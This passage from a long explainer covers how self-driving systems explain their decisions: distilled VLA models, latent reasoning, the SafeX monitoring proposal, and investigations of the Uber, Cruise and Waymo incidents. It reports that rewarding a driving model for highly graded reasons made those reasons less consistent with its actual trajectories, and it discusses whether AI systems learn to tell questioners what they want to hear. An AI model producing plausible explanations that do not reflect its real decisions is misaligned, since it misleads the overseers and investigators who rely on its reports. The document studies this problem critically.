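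The last row assumes ordinary speech, at about 150 words a minute. With a model as fast as Alpamayo 2 Edge, most of the delay in a spoken explanation is speaking time, which can be reduced with a two-word message but not with a faster chip.

### Smaller models

Developers can save time by distilling a large model, which means training a smaller one to imitate it. Leiphone's *英伟达博客发声：她不一样，她懂显卡 ( bushi )，她懂端到端！*, a Chinese trade-press article, reports that Alpamayo 2 Edge has about 2.45 billion parameters in its vision-language model and 0.2 billion in its action expert. Alpamayo 2 Edge learned from explanations that a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, wrote for recorded driving. NVIDIA's public data include 3.7 million such explanations and about 115,000 hours of video.

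The smaller model's sentences can be just as readable, but they imitate the larger model's explanations and may have little to do with why the smaller model brakes. Leiphone also warns that the labels can pass on the larger model's biases.

Developers can also keep the large model outside the car and use it to check the small one, as Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* recommends. This can reveal scenes where the two disagree. But if a company showed a passenger the large model's explanation, that explanation would describe a model that was not driving the car. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, which does not list the Edge model, calls the Alpamayo models cloud-side teachers and says their explanations make driving decisions auditable. If a car runs a distilled model, an auditor needs to examine that model's decisions.

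A car may not need a large language model to drive well. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only driving model with 68 million parameters that scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. It was trained in less than a day on eight processors. This is only one simulator result, but it weakens the case that generating written reasons improves driving. Developers might then have to justify the extra computation by the value of the explanations.

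### Writing reasons only in hard scenes

According to Leiphone, Alpamayo 2 Edge outputs a special marker instead of an explanation during routine driving, then generates the trajectory as usual. NVIDIA has not described a separate program for identifying hard scenes, so the model has to learn when to write an explanation.

This reduces the average delay but not the delay in hard scenes. If *T*₀ is the time without text, *p* the share of scenes with text, *n* the number of tokens and τ the time per token, the average is

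$$\bar{T} = T_0 + p\,n\,\tau$$

Suppose *T*₀ is 0.15 seconds and the model writes a 40-token explanation in one scene out of ten, at 20 milliseconds per token. The average time is 0.23 seconds, but the scenes with an explanation take 0.95 seconds, and a quick reaction is most likely to matter in those scenes.

Silence is also ambiguous, because a model that fails to detect a cyclist will probably treat the road as routine and write no explanation. NVIDIA's labelling method may add to the problem because it places explanations where the recorded car changes its behaviour. A car that should have braked but drove on has not changed its behaviour, so the model may have had little training in explaining why a car did not brake.

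### Explaining after the event

If the car generates the explanation after acting, the explanation does not delay braking, so it can be longer and come from a slower model. However, an explanation generated after the trajectory cannot have influenced that trajectory.

A program could use the extra time to check the explanation with a counterfactual test, rerunning the model on images with the pedestrian removed. Alpamayo 2 Edge uses 22 images from six cameras for each plan, along with 20 past positions of the car and the route instruction. The car would have to save all these inputs, as well as the random numbers used to generate the trajectory and the software version. Otherwise, the rerun might produce a different trajectory from the one the car planned, and the program would explain the wrong trajectory.

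Rerunning the model takes a fraction of a second, but editing six camera views convincingly probably takes much longer, so an explanation that depends on those edits would come too late for a driver deciding whether to override the car.

### Reasoning in vectors

A language model normally turns its internal numbers into a word at each step and adds that word to the input for the next step. In latent reasoning, the model instead passes on lists of its internal numbers, called vectors. *LaST-VLA* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced written reasons with 48 vectors. Of these, 36 represent how the scene will change over short, medium and long periods, and 12 represent its three-dimensional layout.

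The vectors acquire these roles during training, when small added networks compare them with the internal features of two existing models, one that predicts video and one that reconstructs 3D scenes. In the first training stage, the trajectory generator cannot use the camera image directly, so visual information has to reach it through the vectors. In the second stage and in the finished model, it can also use the image directly.

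The researchers compared four versions on NAVSIM after reinforcement learning:

| Reasoning | Overall score | No at-fault collisions | Stays on drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 98.5 | 94.3 | 79.6 |
| Written | 87.2 | 98.3 | 94.0 | 83.0 |
| Vectors without the added training targets | 89.8 | 98.6 | 96.8 | 84.6 |
| Vectors with the added training targets | 91.3 | 98.7 | 97.9 | 86.7 |

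Written reasons raised the overall score only because the car made more progress. The scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time gap all fell slightly. The vectors scored higher than text on all of these. But the planner that drove on stored memories scored 91.1 on the same benchmark, so these scores are weak evidence that a model reasons about current traffic.

Luo and colleagues present latent reasoning as more efficient than text but report no latency measurements. Their model generates its 48 vectors one after another, as it would words, which takes about three times as many steps as Alpamayo 1 used for its short explanations. Tang and colleagues cite a better case for speed, OneVL, which uses only six latent positions and took 4.46 seconds, compared with 6.58 for a version with written reasons. Even so, a car at 50 km/h travels 62 metres in 4.46 seconds.

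Nobody can read the vectors directly. An engineer might be able to recover a rough layout of the scene from them, but a layout does not identify the object that made the car brake. It is less clear how much faithfulness is lost without the text. The KAIST experiments found that changing written reasons often barely changes the trajectory, so removing them may lose little information about the real cause. The vectors are not guaranteed to contain the cause either, since the finished model can also act on the image. Removing the text does eliminate a consistency check that takes little compute, because software no longer has a sentence to compare with the trajectory.

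### When another component takes over

An explanation of the planner explains the car's behaviour only if the car follows the planner. In the CW-Net cyclist test, a separate emergency system stopped the car. In a subtler case, the planner might propose braking at 2 metres per second squared and a rule-based safeguard might increase this to 6. "Slowing for a pedestrian" would be correct, but a passenger thrown against the seat belt would want to know why the car braked so hard, and the explanation omits the safeguard that caused it.

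Explaining a car's behavior is even harder when remote staff intervene. If someone in a control room tells a stopped taxi to take another route, the reason for the change depends on what that person saw and decided. Neither the planner nor the safeguard can provide that reason, so the company has to record the instruction alongside the car's data.

The software that writes the message should therefore check which component determined the final action before it looks for a reason. For each moment, the log should record the planner's proposal, any change made by a safeguard or a person, and the command that reached the brakes. Engineers need to know if the safeguard often corrects the planner, even when every ride looks smooth.

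Even a single model can have this problem. NVIDIA says that Alpamayo 2 Super's trajectories and written reasons together help developers diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action generation. But Leiphone reports that in Alpamayo 2 Edge, the action expert's training errors do not change the vision-language model that supplies its input. If the text is right but the trajectory is wrong, an engineer might blame the action expert when the error was in the numbers it received and did not show in the text.

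### Choosing one message

A model that replans every 175 milliseconds makes about 23 plans while the car speaks one ten-word sentence, and the main reason for its plan may change several times before the sentence ends. Suppose the main reason is a pedestrian in 80% of plans and the car ahead in the other 20%, at random. A screen that showed the main reason for each plan would change almost twice a second.

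Designers could make the screen wait until five plans in a row have the same new reason. In this example, random mentions of the car ahead would occur in all five plans of a given run only about 0.03% of the time. But five plans take almost 0.9 seconds, so the screen would also hide a false detection that lasted half a second and made the car brake sharply. The log should still record the reason for every plan, and urgent messages, such as a request to take over, should appear without the wait.

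Uncertainty is harder to show because the model may not provide a usable measure of it. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) notes that the released version of Alpamayo 1.5 can generate several trajectories but gives no confidence or score for ranking them. To compare how varied the trajectories were, the researchers sampled 16 per frame, one at a time because of memory limits, which a car would have little time to do.

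Even with enough time, counting trajectories could mislead people. If 12 of the 16 stop and 4 drive on, the chance that someone is on the crossing is not necessarily 75%. The model may have learned that human drivers differ in what they do in such situations. If it has missed the pedestrian, all 16 may drive on. Before showing a percentage, a company would have to check how often stopping was right in scenes with the same split. Until then, showing "rain on camera" is safer if the car can measure the rain directly.

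### Testing the explanations, and retesting them

NVIDIA uses a model called AlpaJudge to grade written reasons. One version compares them with a reference explanation without the images, so it cannot detect errors in the reference itself. A second version receives the front camera images and the car's past and future manoeuvres. It works only offline because it uses future manoeuvres. Leiphone reports that 60% of this version's grade depends on whether the reasons fit the action and are safe. The other 40% depends on whether they match the scene, include the important elements and are causally consistent.

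The choice of judge matters a lot. In an experiment on Alpamayo 2 Super, training with AlpaJudge as the reward raised the model-based grade by 10.2% and human ratings by 11.4%. A baseline reward raised the model-based grade by 13.4% but human ratings by only 1.8%. A developer who looked only at the automatic grades would have picked the method that improved human ratings less. AlpaJudge's better result still only shows that the explanations became more plausible, and doesn't establish that they are faithful.

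Kuznietsov and colleagues call for rigorous testing of heat maps, attention maps and similar methods, especially where they fail. None of the studies of these add-on explanations in their review included a user study. Testers could create faults with known causes in a complete car. They could hide a pedestrian from the perception system, trigger the emergency brake or delay the message, then check whether the display shows the right component in time. They should also include cases where the correct output is "cause unknown".

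Software updates can invalidate these tests. After retraining, an internal number that used to represent a cyclist may represent something else, so engineers would have to check concept classifiers and sparse autoencoders again. Changes meant only to make a model faster can also invalidate the tests. The *FlashDrive* optimizations reduced the error of a single Alpamayo 1 trajectory from 1.87 to 1.66 metres but raised the best-of-six error from 0.80 to 0.91 metres. The faster version evidently drives differently, so its explanations need new tests.

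A company could keep a fixed set of scenes with known causes and rerun them after every update. If the updated system correctly explains 300 randomly chosen scenes, its error rate on similar scenes is probably below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. The company would need to replace the scenes occasionally, or developers would start to tune the explanations to them.

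### SafeX

In most of these designs, an explanation affects safety only if a person acts on it. Kuznietsov and colleagues propose a framework called SafeX, in which the same system explains the car to users and monitors it for faults. The system answers users' questions with information from the perception, planning and control modules. A monitor for each module also checks that module's output and reports problems.

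In the first of two proposed versions, the modules are black boxes with other methods attached. Heat maps show what affected perception, and a separate model predicts perception errors from environmental conditions. A concept bottleneck model checks the pedestrian detections, a decision tree checks the planner's decisions, and another model gives causal explanations for those decisions. In the second version, the modules are interpretable by design. For example, the planner searches a tree of possible manoeuvres, which an engineer can inspect afterwards. Interpretable functions can also serve as a fallback when a monitor flags black-box behaviour it cannot verify.

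At the crossing, the main detector might miss the pedestrian while the concept bottleneck model detects them. The monitor would report the disagreement, a simpler planner could slow the car, and the screen could show "Slowing, possible pedestrian on the right". This explanation is likely to be faithful, because the same disagreement caused both the message and the braking.

SafeX is a conceptual proposal that Kuznietsov and colleagues do not demonstrate in a car or simulation. They hope that several layers will catch faults that one would miss. If three monitors each miss 10% of faults independently, together they miss 0.1%. But if they learned from the same data and share blind spots, they could still miss close to 10%. The claim that the monitoring system could be a tool for "comprehensive safety guarantees" therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

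False alarms could also be a serious problem. If three monitors each check the car five times a second and wrongly report a fault once in 10,000 checks, the car gets more than five false alarms an hour. Each could cause unnecessary braking and a confusing message. Kuznietsov and colleagues also warn that monitors must not take too long or use up the main system's computing resources, which are already scarce in a car running a VLA model. Monitors are even harder to design for an end-to-end model, because it may have no separate perception output for them to check.

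A first test could run SafeX on a car computer in simulation, with deliberately created faults, and compare it with the same monitors without explanations. The test would measure the delay, the false alarms, and how much the explanations help a driver or an engineer beyond monitoring alone.

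## Explaining crashes and failures to investigators and the public

Investigators can spend months working out why a car crashed, whereas a driver would have needed an explanation within two seconds. But investigators can only use the data the car saved, and the company that built the software usually holds most of it.

### What the car records

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, published its findings the following year. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on several kinds of record:

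| Record | Came from | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software log | Uber | Detections, labels, predicted paths, planned and actual movements |
| Extra cameras | Uber | The road ahead and behind, and the safety driver's face |
| Dashboard tablet log | Uber | Everything on the screen and every touch |
| Factory-fitted control modules | The Volvo itself | 8–15 seconds of data around the impact |
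| Video-streaming records | Streaming companies, through the police | What the driver's phone account was playing |

Investigators checked Uber's figures for the car's movements against the Volvo data, and the two agreed. But the Volvo modules contained no data on how Uber's software had labelled the pedestrian, so the investigators relied on Uber's log and on a playback that Uber produced at their request.

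Independent records also contradicted the driver's statement. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet moments before the crash. According to its log, she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

Video can also mislead. In the footage from the car's forward cameras, the pedestrian appears only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Four days after the crash, police placed an officer in dark clothing at the site with a bicycle, under the same lighting. A second officer, approaching in the car at walking pace, could see her from 194 metres away. The second officer knew where to look, so an unprepared driver would probably have had to be closer to see her, but investigators at the site also found visibility considerably better than in the video.

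### The last six seconds in Tempe

The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h. NTSB investigators used the log to reconstruct what followed:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
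| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from what objects of that type usually do. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the previous positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object. The only labels that lasted long enough to build up a history were "vehicle" and "bicycle", and the software then predicted that she would travel along her lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

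The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. It then began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second delay in braking. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the driver time to take over, but nothing alerted the driver when it began. When the delay ended, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. Its design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman 0.2 seconds later at 63 km/h.

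The delay is the most shocking detail, but the earlier predictions mattered more. Uber limited the software to a deceleration *a* of 7 metres per second squared, and limited how quickly braking could build up, *j*, to 5 metres per second cubed. From a speed *v*, the stopping distance is then

$$d = v\,t_b - \frac{j\,t_b^3}{6} + \frac{\left(v - \tfrac{1}{2}\,j\,t_b^2\right)^2}{2a}\qquad\text{with}\qquad t_b=\frac{a}{j}$$

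At 19.9 metres per second, the car needs about 42 metres to stop, including the 1.4 seconds braking takes to build up. Based on the recorded speeds, it was 42 metres from the impact about 2.2 seconds beforehand, but only 22 metres away when the delay began. Braking immediately at that point would not have prevented the collision, but it would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 50–55 km/h, which might have affected her injuries. To stop in time within Uber's limits, the software would have had to recognise at least a second earlier that she was crossing.

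The NTSB's preliminary report, the first official account, instead emphasised the car's disabled emergency braking. Covering the report, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED wrote that the car did not slow down because this built-in system was disabled. Uber switched off Volvo's braking system whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three.

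Uber also ran a simulation, using software from September 2018. The newer version identified her as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and braked in time. Both simulations are counterfactual tests, but each company was testing its own product. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Uber had changed several things at once, so its simulation does not show which change prevented the crash.

### The driver and the company

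While the car was moving, the driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and looked up from the final glance about one second before impact. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

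The investigators then asked why she had stopped watching. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and people who supervise a system that nearly always works tend to relax. Uber had done little to counter this. In autumn 2017 it went from two people per car to one, which let it run more cars. It rarely checked the video of its drivers, even though checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule. Its self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed these failures as contributing factors and traced them to an inadequate safety culture.

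Uber also knew about the hazard. Its drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included motorised dummies that crossed the same way. Yet the software's design made no allowance for such pedestrians. An explanation limited to the software would have missed Uber's knowledge of the hazard, and focusing only on the driver would have suggested little beyond replacing her.

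Uber's changes after the crash each addressed a different part of the explanation. Engineers made the software keep an object's previous positions when its label changed, and they removed the braking delay. Managers put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away.

### What an end-to-end model would have left to read

The timeline exists because Uber's software passed readable labels and predicted paths from one stage to the next. An end-to-end driving model might have recorded only the sensor data, its trajectories and the final commands. Investigators could have established that the sensors picked up the pedestrian and that the car kept going, but they might have found no labels or discarded history.

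They could still have run counterfactual tests by editing the recording to remove the bicycle or add a crosswalk. If the model braked after either edit, they would have learned which circumstances caused it to fail. That would have been useful, but it would not have led to a specific repair as the timeline did. Engineers would probably have had to retrain the model on more recordings of people crossing with bicycles.

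Some end-to-end models also display the objects they detect. A log of these detections would look much like Uber's, but it could easily mislead investigators, because in PARA-Drive the displayed detections have no effect on the trajectory. Investigators would need to treat a VLA model's written reasons with the same caution. If the text read "keeping speed, road clear", they would have to test whether the model had missed the woman or had detected her without mentioning her.

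Even Uber's log, which shows that the label changed from "vehicle" to "other", doesn't show what in the lidar data caused the change. The NTSB table also omits many of the factors used in path prediction.

Much of the account did not depend on the software's internals. Whatever model controlled the car, investigators would still have had the driver's glances, the sight-distance test, the disabled Volvo system and the absence of a second person as evidence. With an end-to-end model, they would have lost most of the technical explanation but little of the organisational one.

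### What Cruise's car did in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 6 metres.

Cruise (2024) filed reports from two investigations of these events with California's Public Utilities Commission. The engineering firm Exponent examined the car, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's conduct. Exponent's engineers replayed the recorded data frame by frame in Webviz, Cruise's visualisation software. They concluded that the first impact was probably unavoidable. The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, and to avoid her the car would have had to start braking the instant she landed.

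The car's movement after the impact was avoidable. The software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to determine where an impact had occurred. The woman was lying so close to the car that the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because the lane's edge was wrong on the map, the software did not classify the car's position as a stopping place.

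The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then set off and reached 12 km/h. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the car's left-hand camera the whole time. The car stopped only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, it could have continued for up to 30 metres.

As in Tempe, the software's classification of the pedestrian was unstable. Exponent's analysis for Cruise rules this out as the cause of the dragging, because after a collision the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it were a person. The software's estimate of her position mattered instead. An investigator who reasoned by analogy with the Uber case would have given a plausible explanation and fixed the wrong part.

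### What Cruise knew and what it told people

Cruise's filing includes a detailed timeline from Quinn Emanuel, whose lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | The crash |
| Within minutes | Cruise receives a 14-second video that ends before the dragging |
| 2:14 a.m. | The full 45-second video is ready, but no employee gets a notification |
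| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer works out from other data that the car probably dragged her, and posts this in a channel with 77 colleagues |
| 6:00 a.m. | A meeting of more than 100 people discusses it |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff learn that the full video is available |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs the federal road safety regulator without mentioning the dragging |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends the regulator the full video |
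| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise's first written report omits the dragging |

The regulator was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Before the briefing, Cruise's staff identified the dragging as their "biggest issue" and prepared an answer in case someone asked about it. They planned to play the full video without explaining it. But the engineer was presenting from home over a poor connection, and the video kept freezing or going blank. Nobody on the call described what the regulators had missed.

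A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first written report. The form required a description of events before, during and after the crash, but his managers approved a text that left the dragging out. In the ten-day report, Cruise stated that it had nothing to update. It included the dragging only in the 30-day report, after consulting General Motors.

Cruise gave reporters a worse account. Its executives were preoccupied with correcting early stories that blamed their car for the whole crash, and they were right that the Nissan had hit the woman first. But hours after senior colleagues knew that the car had moved again, the press staff were still telling reporters that it had stopped immediately after impact. They also showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging.

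In its consent order with Cruise, NHTSA acknowledged that it had received the full video before the first written report, but still faulted the report for omitting what the car did after it stopped. This criticism seems right. A regulator watching nine camera views at once can easily miss a pair of legs at the edge of one of them, so Cruise still had a duty to explain what the video showed.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The DMV said Cruise had never told it about the dragging, while Cruise's staff said they had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel could not conclusively establish which video the DMV saw. Newsday reported that Cruise received a $1.5 million federal penalty and recalled all 950 of its cars. The state also fined Cruise $112,500, according to EVMagz's *NHTSA Fines General Motors' Cruise $1.5 Million for Crash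 Reporting Violations*. Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that staff had set out to deceive them. That conclusion deserves caution because the firm interviewed no regulators and its clients were Cruise and General Motors. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about General Motors' own. Later that year, Cruise admitted in an agreement with the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

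Exponent was also working for Cruise and relied on Cruise's data, and the public version of its analysis has long passages blacked out, including most of the section on how the software tracked the woman just before impact. Fortune (2024) notes that the investigation never established exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff saw that evening.

No advance in interpretability would have fixed the briefings, because Cruise's engineers knew the central fact within about six hours without analyzing a neural network. That fact did not reach the paralegal who wrote the report, and the people who briefed the regulators did not volunteer it.

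### Waymo in the construction zones

Three years later, the DMV restricted Waymo for a different reason. On 11 November 2026, it barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Brian Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones, with incidents on Route 101 and Interstate 280. In a widely shared video, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides nationwide, which affected five of its service areas. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the restriction will last until the company corrects the problems.

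Waymo attributed the stoppage to "recent freeway construction zone encounters", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026). This describes where the cars were but not why they drove in. Several causes are possible, and each would need a different repair. The perception system may have missed the cones, or an out-of-date map may have shown an open lane. The planner may have misjudged which side of the cones was closed, or a remote worker may have given a bad instruction.

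Engineers could probably rule out some of these using Waymo's logs. If the cones are missing from the list of detected objects, perception is the most likely cause. If they are on the list, the cause is harder to identify, because Waymo's trajectory generator does not rely on that list alone. Engineers would also need to find out why Waymo's checking layer allowed the cars to proceed.

People outside the company had much less information. They could watch the video and compare a car's position with the road closure to establish that the car went where it should not have gone, but they could not tell from this whether a proposed fix addressed the cause. This was Waymo's second freeway pause of 2026, and outsiders would need to know the causes of both to judge whether the first repair had failed or the second problem was new.

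### Recorded, understood, shared

| | Was the cause recorded? | Was it understood? | Was it shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Yes, including labels and predicted paths | Yes, but only after the crash | Yes, in a public report 20 months later |
| Cruise | Yes, including nine camera views | The dragging within hours, its technical cause by December | Late, and with parts of the analysis blacked out |
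| Waymo | Probably, in the company's logs | Unclear from outside | Only the type and place of the incidents |

The Uber account is the most complete, mainly because an independent agency questioned everyone involved and published what it found. But the agency depended on Uber's cooperation for nearly everything it learned about the software. In the Cruise case, the company hired its own investigators and decided what to black out.

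Uber's software could have kept changing pedestrians' labels in the same way on earlier trips that ended without a crash. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and searching the logs for pedestrians whose labels kept changing might have exposed the fault before anyone died. Engineers can run such a search only if the software records labels. With an end-to-end model, they would have to search for odd behaviour instead, such as late braking near pedestrians, but a car that passes someone safely by luck may not behave oddly.

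## What companies, regulators and courts ask of explanations

If an engineer proves that a planner brakes for brake lights and ignores pedestrians, nobody is safer until someone changes the car. The finding has to reach someone who has access to the model and its logs, can understand them, has the authority to delay a release or recall a fleet, and has a reason to do so. These may be four different people. The engineer can read the logs but can't stop the release, and the executive who can stop it may earn a bonus for opening in more cities.

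In the essay *Please Explain*, the Amsterdam organisation researchers Hafermalz and Huysman (2021) argue that research on explainable AI has mostly overlooked the workplace. Ethicists discuss what society is owed, while computer scientists try to explain a model to a generic user with a task. In 2019, for instance, an expert group advising the European Commission wanted organisations to explain why they had deployed an AI system and how far it shaped their decisions. Hafermalz and Huysman knew of no technical project that attempted this, and a heat map can't explain a decision such as Uber's to go from two people per test car to one.

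The purpose of an explanation also affects what goes into it. A company that wants the public to accept its cars can leave out whatever would worry people, but an explanation meant to hold the company to account has to include it. Hafermalz and Huysman doubt that demanding an account always produces a true one, because people tend to give the answer they expect the questioner to accept. They ask whether AI systems will learn to do the same. Something like this has already happened in driving. When NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo-R1 for giving reasons that were graded highly, the reasons became less consistent with the model's trajectories. If approval authorities accepted written reasons as proof of safety, developers would have a strong motive to train models to give reasons the authorities like.

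In *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl similarly treat explanation as something that happens between people in a particular setting. With colleagues, they later proposed "social transparency", in which a system also shows who acted on its earlier outputs, when and why. In their example, a salesperson considering an AI's recommended price can see which colleagues ignored similar recommendations and why. At a car company, an engineer investigating late braking might see that two colleagues had reported the same thing last month and that a manager had dismissed it as a false alarm. This history could easily be more useful than a better heat map. But Ehsan and colleagues tested the idea by interviewing people about a mock-up, so it is unclear whether staff would keep such a record honestly if they expected a lawyer to read it.

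The organisational argument rests mostly on essays and case studies. The Cruise case fits it well, since the company's engineers knew about the dragging within hours, yet the company left it out of its first written report. However, the argument can understate how useful explanations are. A published explanation can give a company an incentive to act that it previously lacked, because a company that ignores a known cause will look much worse after the next crash.

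### One crash, several questions

For the University of Ottawa doctoral thesis *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, Patel (2026) asked 26 people what they would want to know about a series of crashes. Between January 2018 and January 2022, Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit stationary emergency and road-maintenance vehicles 16 times. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. The participants included five engineers, three AI developers, seven drivers, four police officers, two lawyers, two judges and an insurance employee.

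One participant asked what the car had perceived, why it had steered and braked as it did, why it had disengaged and how its designers had trained it. Another asked about all of these except the disengagement. Patel concludes that the same person needs several explanations of one event and that different people need different ones.

Because Autopilot disengaged in the last second before impact, a record that it was "off" at impact would be accurate but might mislead a reader into blaming the driver. At 100 km/h a car travels less than 28 metres in that second, so the driver had almost no chance to do anything.

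Patel could not recruit any crash investigators, car-industry staff, lawmakers or transport officials, and two judges can't represent the courts. She also had no access to Tesla's models, so she could not test whether any existing method would answer the questions people asked. The study is good evidence that people's questions differ, but it doesn't reliably show what any one profession needs.

Research inside the industry has concentrated on the more basic problem of specifying perception systems and their training data. Habibullah et al. (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed Swedish practitioners, including machine learning engineers, testers and a safety engineer. The interviewees had trouble writing requirements for perception in advance, dividing them among components and tracing them afterwards. *Automotive Perception Software Development*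 (2023), based on group interviews and a workshop in the same industry, found that carmakers and their suppliers struggle to specify the training data and labels they need, partly because they lack good measures of data quality.

Both studies bear on whether a company can use an explanation, though neither was about explainability. For example, engineers might find that a network missed a pedestrian because the people labelling its training images often skipped pedestrians behind railings. If no contract specified how to label such pedestrians, the carmaker, the software supplier and the labelling firm could each say that the repair is someone else's job.

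The table below imagines that the planner with the brake-light shortcut drives over a crossing with no traffic ahead and injures someone.

| Who asks | Main question | Useful evidence | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Which cue did the planner respond to? | Counterfactual tests on the saved recording | Retrain or replace the planner |
| Safety assessor | Should the company have found this before release? | The company's safety argument and test records | Refuse or withdraw approval |
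| Insurer | Who pays, and how often will this happen? | Evidence of fault, claims by software version | Settle, recover money from the manufacturer, change prices |
| Investigator | What would prevent another crash like it? | Logs, interviews, company records | Publish findings and recommendations |
| Court | Did a defect or someone's carelessness cause the injury? | Evidence that both sides can challenge | Award damages or impose a penalty |

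Only the engineer always needs to know what happened inside the model. An insurer can set a price from claims without knowing about the shortcut, just as it does for human drivers without knowing what they were thinking. A court might need only proof that the car should have given way and didn't. The shortcut matters in court when several parties could be responsible, for example if the carmaker blames the supplier's planner and the supplier blames the carmaker's cameras.

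*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems that can follow such a crash. A responsibility gap arises if nobody can settle whether a person or the system caused it, and a liability gap arises if it is unclear who has to compensate the victim. A faithful explanation can narrow the responsibility gap. Closing the liability gap takes a law or a contract, and a legislature doesn't need to understand neural networks to require, for example, that the manufacturer pay.

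### Secrecy and liability

A good explanation of a failure can hurt the company that produces it by revealing to competitors what the sensors miss or where the training data are sparse. Even Habibullah et al. could not release their raw interviews, because the participants had shared sensitive information about their companies.

Liability is probably the bigger obstacle. Safety requires engineers to write messages such as "the planner seems to ignore pedestrians when there's no car ahead." If the company then delays the repair and someone is hurt, that message may become the best evidence against it. Company lawyers therefore have reason to discourage written speculation, even though engineers start looking for a cause by speculating. Companies also have reason to avoid running counterfactual tests, because they might have to disclose bad results.

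Aviation deals with this partly by separating learning from blame. US law, for example, keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, recommends formal procedures like aviation's so that every company learns from any one company's incident. This seems sensible, but it works only if investigators can get the data without relying on the company's goodwill.

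The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also gives companies a reason to explain their systems. It covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under it, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court may also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right. A company that can explain its planner can therefore benefit from doing so, at least when the explanation is in its favour.

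### Recording, reporting, justifying and explaining

Omeiza and colleagues describe the Molly problem, a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union. A driverless car with nobody inside hits a girl named Molly as she crosses the road alone, and there are no witnesses.

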